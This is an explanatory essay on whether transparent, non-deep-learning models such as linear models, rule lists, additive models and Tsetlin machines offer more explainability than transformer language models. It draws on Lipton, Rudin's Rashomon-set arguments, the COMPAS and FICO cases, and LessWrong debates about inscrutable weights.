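# Whether transparent, non-deep-learning algorithms can offer more explainability than transformer language models

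## What counts as a transparent learner and as an explanation

A machine-learning algorithm uses examples to produce a model. The model then turns new inputs into outputs, for example by labelling an email as spam or answering a question. A model's explainability is how much a person can truthfully and usefully say about why it gives the outputs it gives. A transparent learner is an algorithm that produces a model people can read without a second tool to interpret it, in the form of weights on words, logical rules, counts or stored examples. Transformer language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots, store what they have learned in billions of numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do.

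*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) counts rules, decision trees and logistic regression among the traditional techniques for processing language, and says the later move to deep learning improved quality but made models less readable. Whether the older techniques explain more depends on what "explain" means, because the word has several meanings in this literature and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

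### How a transformer language model works

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words; one version of Meta's Llama, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and the model passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors before it, in proportions the model computes anew for every text. A feed-forward network, the other half of the layer, then changes each vector separately. The model uses the last vector to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

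Training sets the weights, the numbers that the layers multiply these vectors by. Anyone can download and read the weights of an open model, and every multiplication is ordinary arithmetic, but no single weight means anything on its own.

Part of the reason is that the order of the numbers is arbitrary. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can shuffle the hidden units of a feed-forward network, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, and get the same output for every input. Shuffling alone would be harmless, since each unit still does the same calculation. A more serious problem is that one can also change the values of the weights throughout a transformer without changing its predictions, as *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves. The method uses any orthogonal matrix Q, which amounts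 to a rotation or a reflection. Q multiplies the table that turns tokens into vectors and every matrix that writes to the vectors, and the transpose of Q multiplies every matrix that reads from them, including the last one. Because Q times its transpose is the identity, the two multiplications cancel when the next block reads the vector.

For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and the weights applied to it are (2, 1), the result is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. Rotating both by ninety degrees gives the vector (−4, 3) and the weights (−1, 2), and the result is still (−4)×(−1) + 3×2 = 10. Someone who took the first weight, 2, as a sign that the first number counts strongly in favour would now find −1 in its place, even though the model behaves identically.

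The proof applies to networks that rescale their vectors between blocks using RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which treats one direction differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. The rotation also leaves the hidden units inside a feed-forward network unchanged, so a unit there could still represent something. A transformer may well have readable structure, but nobody will find it by examining the weights one at a time.

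### Models that people can read directly

The simplest transparent learner for text is a linear model on a bag of words, which is the words in a text without their order. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) teaches a version with one weight for each word and class. For each class, the model multiplies the word counts by their weights and adds up the results, then chooses the class with the highest score. The weights could also be put in any order, but each would stay attached to its word.

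A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the word "refund" occurs, and each result leads to another test or to an output. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits the text gives the output.

Additive models extend the linear model by replacing "weight times count" with a curve for each input. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the output as F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ). A person can plot each fᵢ and see what its input does at every value. Later versions add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of inputs, which can still be plotted on a flat chart.

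An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each token followed the same few preceding tokens in its training text. If "on" came after "the cat sat" in 80 cases out of 100, a plain n-gram model gives it a probability of 0.8, and those 80 cases are the explanation. A nearest-neighbour learner stores its training examples and copies the answer from those most similar to the new text. Those few examples are the explanation, but it is complete only if people can also understand how similarity is measured.

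The Tsetlin machine, the least familiar of these, learns a set of clauses, each of which joins the presence or absence of certain words with AND, such as "wonderful AND NOT dull". *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) describes how small automata determine during training which words go into each clause, how half the clauses for a class vote for it and half against, and how the machine predicts the class with the highest net vote. *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* (2018), an early application to text, compares the clauses to library search queries built from AND, OR and NOT.

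### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

These models are transparent in different senses. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called their models interpretable without defining the word ("interpretability" and "explainability" are near-synonyms in this literature). He proposed assessing transparency at three levels.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks human capacities are limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

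Decomposability requires each input, parameter and step to have a meaning that someone can state. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might read "blood pressure over 150". A model with obscure inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic.

Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, training can be proven to converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, whereas deep learning offers no such guarantee. This is reassuring when a model has to be retrained every week, but it does little to explain why the model classified a particular review as negative. Simulatability and decomposability therefore matter more in what follows.

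### A classifier with four weights, and with 50,000

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative and has weights for only four words. It scores the review "Slow and at times dull, but funny, with a wonderful last scene." The model adds a constant, called the bias, to every score, following the standard method in *Logistic Regression* (Tsvetkov, 2022). The calculation below uses invented weights.

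| Term | Weight | Times in the review | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | +2.1 | 1 | +2.1 |
| funny | +1.3 | 1 | +1.3 |
| slow | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| dull | −1.7 | 1 | −1.7 |
| bias | +0.1 | | +0.1 |
| Score | | | +0.9 |

A score above zero means "positive". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts the score of 0.9 into a probability of about 0.71. The table already contains the explanation, which is that "wonderful" added the most to the score and the two favourable words together (3.4) outweighed the two unfavourable ones (2.6). Removing either favourable word would have flipped the label, since the score would have been −1.2 without "wonderful" and −0.4 without "funny".

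The model as a whole is just as transparent. Each of the four words is either present or absent, so there are only sixteen possible cases, few enough to write out by hand. The model classifies ten as positive and six as negative. One of the ten is a review that contains none of the four words, which is classified as positive only because of the bias. The model's owner might want to correct that.

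If the same model had 50,000 weights, one for each word in its vocabulary, a 200-word review would still use at most 200 of them, because absent words contribute nothing. At five seconds a word, a person could look up and add those weights in about a quarter of an hour. The explanation of that one label would be longer than before but just as exact. Reading all the weights at one per second would take almost fourteen hours, and nobody would then be able to hold the whole model in mind. There are 2 to the power of 50,000 possible combinations of words, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

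The large linear model is no longer simulatable in the strict sense, although its arithmetic hasn't changed. Lipton likewise concludes that rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that simulatability might come in two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction, since the two can grow at different rates. He gives decision trees as an example. A tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions on every path has over a million leaves, but each prediction takes only twenty steps. The bag-of-words model can also be large while each prediction takes relatively few steps.

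A person cannot work through a large transformer's calculations in a reasonable time. The largest version of Llama 2 has about 70 billion weights and uses nearly all of them to predict each token. Going through them at one per second would take more than 2,200 years for a single token. Lipton's compact neural network is a fair counterexample to the claim that linear models are always easier to follow, but a language model of this size is far from compact.

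Decomposability holds up better as the linear model grows, because the weight on "dull" still applies only to "dull" in a model with 50,000 words. But the weight is harder to interpret than it looks. Lipton warns that linear weights are fragile, giving the example of a flu-risk model in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, a film classifier that gains the word "hilarious" may lower its weight on "funny", because the two often occur together. A weight measures what a word adds given all the other words in the model, which are hard to keep in mind when the vocabulary is large.

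Making a transparent model more accurate can also make it harder to understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argues that linear models often need elaborate hand-made inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which work on nearly raw data, and that these inputs may be harder to understand than the original data. He therefore rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable, and asks anyone who makes such a claim to define interpretability first.

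### Explanations from outside the model, and whether they are true

If a model is not transparent, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output made after training. The method may highlight the words that mattered most, write a justification in prose or point to similar examples. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of a text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small readable model to the results. Lipton finds post hoc explanations attractive because the original model loses none of its accuracy. He adds that people can offer only this kind of explanation, since nobody can inspect the workings of their own brain.

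Gao and colleagues give a practical test for telling the two approaches apart, which is whether changing the parts a person can read changes the model's output. In a model that is interpretable by construction, it does, because the model uses those parts to compute its output. For example, setting the weight on "funny" to zero in the four-word classifier turns the label negative. Editing the weights of the small model that LIME fits doesn't change the output of the model it is meant to explain. Danilevsky and colleagues mention the resulting concern that the two models may reach the same answers by entirely different means.

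An explanation can therefore convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and suggests that this may be the worst case.

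Being useful does not make an explanation accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who used it would soon get better at spotting errors, because the highlighting makes less sense when the model is wrong. But the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

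The four-word classifier shows the opposite combination. The review "Slow, dull and not funny; wonderful only as a cure for insomnia" contains the same four words, so it gets the same score, 0.9, and the same label, "positive". The table above is a completely faithful explanation of this output, but any reader will find the reasoning absurd. The explanation is still useful because it shows that the classifier cannot take the word "not" into account.

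Jacovi and Goldberg hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, even for transparent learners. They cite attention, which some researchers took for a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on it. They also doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees. Their doubt seems too strong for the four-word classifier, where the explanation is the calculation itself and loses nothing. It is justified for large models, because showing a user only the ten biggest contributions out of 200, or the hundred biggest weights out of 50,000, gives them a summary that can mislead.

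Researchers have no settled way to measure faithfulness for neural networks. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary by task and model.

### One output, or the model's general behaviour

A local explanation covers a single output, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves over all inputs. For the classifier with 50,000 weights, a person could explain the output for one review in a quarter of an hour, but could not explain the classifier's overall behaviour. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) observes that a decision tree offers both kinds of explanation, since the path an input takes through the tree is the local explanation and the tree itself is the global one.

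Research on language has mostly addressed the first question. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues surveyed, 46 explained individual predictions and only 4 explained the model as a whole. Some imbalance was likely because their survey covered explanations that justify predictions to an end user. Another reason, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), is that individual predictions are easier to inspect and check.

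Some faults are hard to see by looking at individual predictions. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatics in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withdrawn that treatment. A doctor looking at one asthmatic patient with a low score could easily attribute it to the patient's age or test results. In a linear or additive model, anyone can see that the asthma term lowers the predicted risk for every patient with the disease, which is the wrong direction for deciding who needs urgent care.

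## The case for choosing a transparent model from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals, courts and lenders should insist on models in which people can see faults like the one with asthma. The usual practice is to train a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to understand, and then add a post hoc explanation. Rudin objects that these explanations are unreliable and that the black box is often no more accurate than a model its users could have read.

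### Why a simpler explanation must differ from the model

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box on every input would equal the black box, which would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. In her example, a readable model agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It explains the other 10% of cases wrongly, and the person who receives the explanation can't tell which cases those are.

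An explanatory model may also work differently from the model it is meant to explain. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that its model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so a linear model could show an effect of race that really came from the other two. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

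Her conclusion that explanations "must be wrong" is stronger than the logic supports, because a statement can leave out most of a model and still be true. If deleting "wonderful" from a review changes the model's label, then it is true that the label depends on "wonderful", whether the model is a transformer or a list of four weights. But a short explanation can't replace the whole model, so it may be of little help with the next review. She also shows how little a true explanation can contain. For one photograph of a dog, a method that highlights the important parts of an image produced almost the same highlighting for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Experiments are needed to find out how often post hoc methods mislead people about transformers.

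### The chart of the trade-off

Unreliable explanations would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate, since a patient might prefer a correct diagnosis to a clear one. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* states the common view that better performance often means less explainability, particularly in deep learning. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated this view with a chart in its call for research on explainable AI. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises.

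Rudin calls the chart a "fictional depiction" because it isn't based on data and neither axis has a scale. She asks which algorithms it compares, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be unfair. She also objects that the chart assumes a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at their results, find mistakes in the data and train again, and a model they can read makes this easier.

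She had seen this happen while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used only a few inputs.

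These objections show that the chart is not evidence for a trade-off, but they don't show that no trade-off exists.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist even where nobody has found one yet. It draws on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same dataset about equally well. He took the name from *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

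Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, for example the fraction of training examples it gets wrong, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss in some large class of models. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance that, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes, the analyst can choose. Suppose the best model misclassifies 270 out of 1,000 loan applicants. If ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies 280 or fewer.

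The larger this set is relative to the class, the more likely it is to include a simple model. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good enough to be in the set. Suppose 526 of the 100,000 are simple and scattered through the class at random. Each has a 99% chance of being outside the set, but the chance that all 526 are outside it is 0.99^526, or about 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models were good enough, it would take 5,156 simple models to make the set about as likely to include one.

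Semenova and colleagues admit that this example is artificial, because real simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic version assumes that every model in the set is within some distance δ of a simple model, and that the loss changes smoothly between neighbouring models. If the set is large enough to hold a ball of radius δ, that ball will contain a simple model, and a set that holds twenty separate balls will contain at least twenty simple models. Small decision trees fit this assumption fairly well because they can approximate bigger ones. But if the simple models are all in one part of the class, even a large set may contain none of them.

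Most of these conditions are hard to verify, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms trained on the data all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

Much of the data that courts, hospitals and banks hold seems to have a large Rashomon set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested within two years depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job, that no dataset records.

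The argument begins with a proof that noise in the labels makes a model's loss more variable. For example, if a model is wrong in 10% of cases and someone flips a fifth of the labels at random, the model becomes wrong in 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The variance of its error on a single case, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

Greater variance makes performance on the training data a less reliable guide to performance on new data. An analyst who tests the model on held-out data will see the gap and switch to simpler models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of these simpler models are good, because extra complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. Across 19 datasets, Semenova and colleagues found that the share of good models fell as the trees or linear models became more complex. In a separate experiment, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets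 and found that the number of good decision trees of a fixed depth rose, on average, as the noise increased.

They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these. The link should also weaken with more data, because the term containing the variance in their formula for the gap between training and test performance shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A hundred times as much data makes that term about ten times smaller, so the analyst has less reason to simplify.

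Rashomon sets can also be very small. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the example of noiseless labels generated by a complicated function. A trained black box is such a function. They therefore argue that a simple model trained to imitate it will usually lose accuracy, whereas one trained on the original noisy labels may lose none.

### Predicting re-arrest and loan default

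Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that does the same job as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. CORELS finds the list that minimises the fraction of training cases misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute and produced three rules:

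- Predict arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. It therefore predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 30-year-old with two. Anyone can also see that the list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record, and can object to that rule.

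Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so it is easy to make a mistake when entering them. If clerks had a 1% chance of mistyping each piece, independently of the others, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake.

The comparison shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire did not make COMPAS more accurate in this county. It is weaker evidence about complicated algorithms, because COMPAS isn't one. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. She cites more direct evidence from other studies, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting re-arrest.

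In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO and several universities ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan default from FICO's credit data and then explain it. Rudin says the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to be possible. A team that included her submitted one anyway and won a prize.

Rudin and colleagues later compared seven models on these data, which have 23 inputs. They tested each model on ten portions of the data, and the figure after ± shows how much the results varied.

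| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Support vector machine (non-linear) | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

Random forests and boosted trees each combine many decision trees, usually far too many to read. The additive risk model at the bottom is the interpretable one from the competition. Its lead is too small to mean much, but the neural network and the boosted trees clearly gained nothing from their complexity. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. Rudin's group ran this comparison and had helped design the additive model, so independent results are stronger evidence.

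The same experiment shows a limit on what a readable model explains. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model performed. Scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised logistic regression's loss by 23% and had no effect on the additive model. Applicants can see exactly why a readable model turned them down, but an equally accurate model might have turned them down for another reason, or accepted them.

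### Other comparisons on tabular data

Loan and court records are tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each variable. Even in credit scoring, other evidence qualifies the FICO result. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that random forests and boosted trees are popular because they predict better than logistic regression. It describes a real trade-off between performance and interpretability for lenders, who must by law give reasons when they refuse credit.

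Across a wider range of data, the loss in accuracy is often small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap of up to a tenth might still matter to a bank. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), on tabular data additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly when the dataset is small, and boosted trees generally beat neural networks. A transparent model for tabular data therefore usually has to match the accuracy of boosted trees, which are also black boxes, rather than that of a deep network.

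*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared additive models with other methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, though for a narrow range of interpretable models. The 2026 study compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a modern form of additive model) and methods that search for a formula were best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently ahead at classification. Someone who decides on a transparent model therefore still has to try several, and those designed to stay small took significantly longer to train in that study.

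Some of these models may be accurate only because they are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that explainable boosting machines learn curves and surfaces too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. He restricted the surface for each pair of inputs to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces. This suggests that making a model truly readable slightly reduces its accuracy, and that comparisons which count every additive model as interpretable understate the loss.

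In *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of machine learning for public policy, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. But they also found that interpretable models were no more explainable than black boxes. This is another challenge to Rudin, because it makes it harder to assume that a person who can read a model will understand it.

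A readable model can also give a poor account of the world. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an experiment with a simulated outcome that depended on a person's age and body mass index. As the relationship became less linear, a linear model became less interpretable as well as less accurate. The paper recommends boosted trees even where the two are equally accurate, because their connection to the training data is easier to interpret. This doesn't contradict Rudin's point about faithfulness, since the linear model's weights still described that model faithfully. But a poor account of the world matters to a doctor who wants to learn about a disease.

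These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows how requiring models to be interpretable can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. The requirement lowers accuracy when it rules out a real pattern in the data, and it can raise accuracy when it stops the model from fitting noise. Whether Rudin's case extends to language depends on how much of the pattern in a text an interpretable model can represent.

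### Whether words are meaningful features

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the input is raw pixels or sound. Text falls somewhere between the two. A word, unlike a pixel, means something on its own, but its meaning can change with context. The number of prior offences means the same thing in every defendant's file, while "funny" means nearly the opposite after "not".

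People can sometimes turn text into structured data. Analysts of the New York grid data built meaningful inputs by hand from free-text repair tickets, but only for one narrow question. Doing this for text in general is much harder. A model could have a separate weight for every ordered pair of adjacent words, including "not funny", but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion such pairs. The model would still miss a "not" three words before "funny".

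Rudin and colleagues themselves say that it is currently clear which algorithms to use for text and images, and they name transformers as one of them. Someone who thinks the trade-off is real for language can therefore accept everything Rudin says about loans and re-arrest. The Rashomon argument depends on there being a simple model near every good one, and for language there often isn't. A bag-of-words model gives the same output for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", whatever its weights. If the task is to say who was bitten, every such model gets at least one of the two sentences wrong, even if there is a large Rashomon set of models that use word order.

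The argument from noise is also weaker for text. Most readers would agree on whether a film review is favourable, while nobody can know today who will be arrested next year. Predicting the next word is harder because several words could often follow. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, and the variance that leads analysts to choose simple models matters less with more data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* observes that deep networks generally perform best when data are plentiful.

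Transparent learners may still match transformers on some text tasks. Rudin and colleagues point out that a Rashomon set can be large even without noise if the classes are far apart, as in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well. Telling recipes from match reports may be just as easy. The accuracy a transparent model loses therefore has to be measured for each text task.

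For data without meaningful features, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into neural networks. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. The comparisons are part of the calculation rather than a post hoc explanation, but a deep network still measures the similarity in a way nobody can read.

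The rule she suggests for policymakers allows for such cases. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A court could not use a neural network to predict re-arrest if a three-rule model did as well. It could still use a transformer to translate a witness statement until someone built an interpretable translator of the same quality.

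## The case that any learner with enough knowledge becomes hard to read

An interpretable translator as good as a transformer would need a great deal of knowledge about words and the things they describe. Several posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argue that any model with that much knowledge would be hard to read, whatever algorithm produced it.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, complained about matrices of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers, which he doubted humans could make safe. (A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a transformer's weights are mostly matrices.) In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous 1a3orn (2023) takes Yudkowsky and others to imply that developers should look for a kind of AI that is easier to interpret, and argues that there probably isn't one.

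### A causal diagram without its labels

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (John Wentworth, 2022) begins with a causal diagram like those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node is a variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. In this one, the season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

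Some invented numbers show what a person can do with this diagram. Suppose in the current season the sprinkler runs on 50% of days and rain falls on 20%, independently, and the pavement is wet whenever either happens. The pavement is therefore wet on 60% of days (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). If someone finds it wet, the chance that it rained is 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

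If letters replace the labels, A affects B and C, either of which switches on D, and D switches on E. When D is on, the chance of C is 33%, and learning that B is on reduces it to 20%. The calculation is the same, but nobody could tell from it that a sprinkler explains the water. The letters could just as well stand for another of Wentworth's examples, in which the season affects his exercise and the temperature of his room, both affect his sleep, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day.

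Wentworth concludes that the labels make the diagram look interpretable even though the mathematics never uses them. He accepts the objection that a causal diagram isn't meant to connect its symbols to the world, but replies that interpretability is about making that connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have connected part of the network to something outside it. They would still have to do the same work for a node labelled "tree", because the label doesn't prove that the node tracks trees. He suggests that deep learning has an advantage here, because unlabelled nodes don't give people false confidence.

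This is a good argument about labels that people attach to learned nodes, but a weaker one about inputs. If someone deleted the names of all 50,000 weights in the film-review classifier, a person could recover them by entering one word at a time and noting which weight the software used. Similarly, the "season" node might get its value from a calendar and the "sprinkler" node from a sensor on the valve. Anyone can check these connections because they are part of the system. Concepts that a learner forms itself, between the input and the output, have no such connections.

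Even without its labels, the diagram also explains something, because it shows which variables affect which. One reader of Wentworth's post asked what would happen if researchers discovered that a neural network was doing standard probabilistic inference on an enormous diagram of this kind. Researchers would consider that a major advance even if they couldn't name any of its nodes. Someone who builds such a diagram directly knows from the start that the system works this way.

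### Five parameters or five thousand

A later commenter on Wentworth's post calls his point true and important but his title too strong. If a probabilistic model can solve a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a deep network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to interpret. But if they needed a trillion and a quadrillion, neither would be interpretable, and the difference in size would hardly matter.

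Five unlabelled nodes form only ten pairs, and someone who watched the pavement for a few weeks could probably work out which node represented the rain, but 5,000 nodes form about 12.5 million pairs. Wentworth's claim therefore holds for models of similar size, and the practical question is how much smaller a transparent model can be.

Another comment on the post suggests that flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as deep networks. The exceptions are processes that people understand well enough to restrict the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, and data so noisy that a simple model extracts everything there is to find, as may be the case with re-arrest. Neither exception fits language very well, because nobody understands writing well enough to predict it from a few equations, and a large collection of text contains far more regularity than a few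 rules could capture.

### Whether the difficulty comes from the subject

1a3orn argues that transformers are hard to read mainly because of what they learn about. A network trained on images develops detectors for lines and curves, then for eyes and faces. Text covers a wider range than images, because people can write about anything that exists, could exist or could not exist. A model that predicts all this text well must represent much of what people know, however it stores that knowledge.

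In the post, 1a3orn thinks it is obvious that no other model trained on all human text would be simpler if it reached the same perplexity as GPT-4. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. 1a3orn predicts that any model that matches transformers on this measure will at first be very difficult to interpret.

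An experiment with human players gives some idea of how much knowledge such a model needs. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, showing them the correct token after each guess. The players were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million weights, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

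Part of the gap may come from the game itself, because people aren't used to text divided into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second game, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and estimated how likely each was. The researchers estimated human perplexity from these answers, and it was again worse than that of small language models. They warn that this partly reflects how bad people are at stating probabilities, but they still consider it very unlikely that even the best human players could beat substantially larger models.

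People predicted text less well than these small models, even though people write more coherently. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and may need to know how common thousands of rare names are. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that researchers who study a language model should expect it to encode more knowledge about the text than they have.

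This result supports 1a3orn's view that a good predictor contains more information than any person could take in. It is weaker evidence that the information must be hard to read, because the experiment measured how well models predict, which depends on how much information they contain but not on how they store it. A telephone directory also contains more than anyone can remember, yet each entry is easy to understand.

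How a model stores its knowledge also affects how hard it is to read. One reader of 1a3orn's post agreed that a conventionally interpretable alternative was unlikely, but objected that transformers add their own difficulties. For example, a single neuron may help to represent several unrelated concepts. The rotation that changes a transformer's weights without changing its predictions also makes it harder to read, whatever the text is about. An n-gram model trained on the same text would have an enormous number of counts, but each would belong to a particular sequence of tokens.

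Another reader imagined a version of ChatGPT that programmers had written by hand in clear, well-commented code. It would use a chess engine to play chess, an algebra package to solve equations and a long list of facts to answer questions. If someone changed the entry for where penguins live from Antarctica to Canada, penguins would appear in its poems about Canada. The program would contain as much knowledge as ChatGPT and would be far too long for one person to read, but a person could understand each part.

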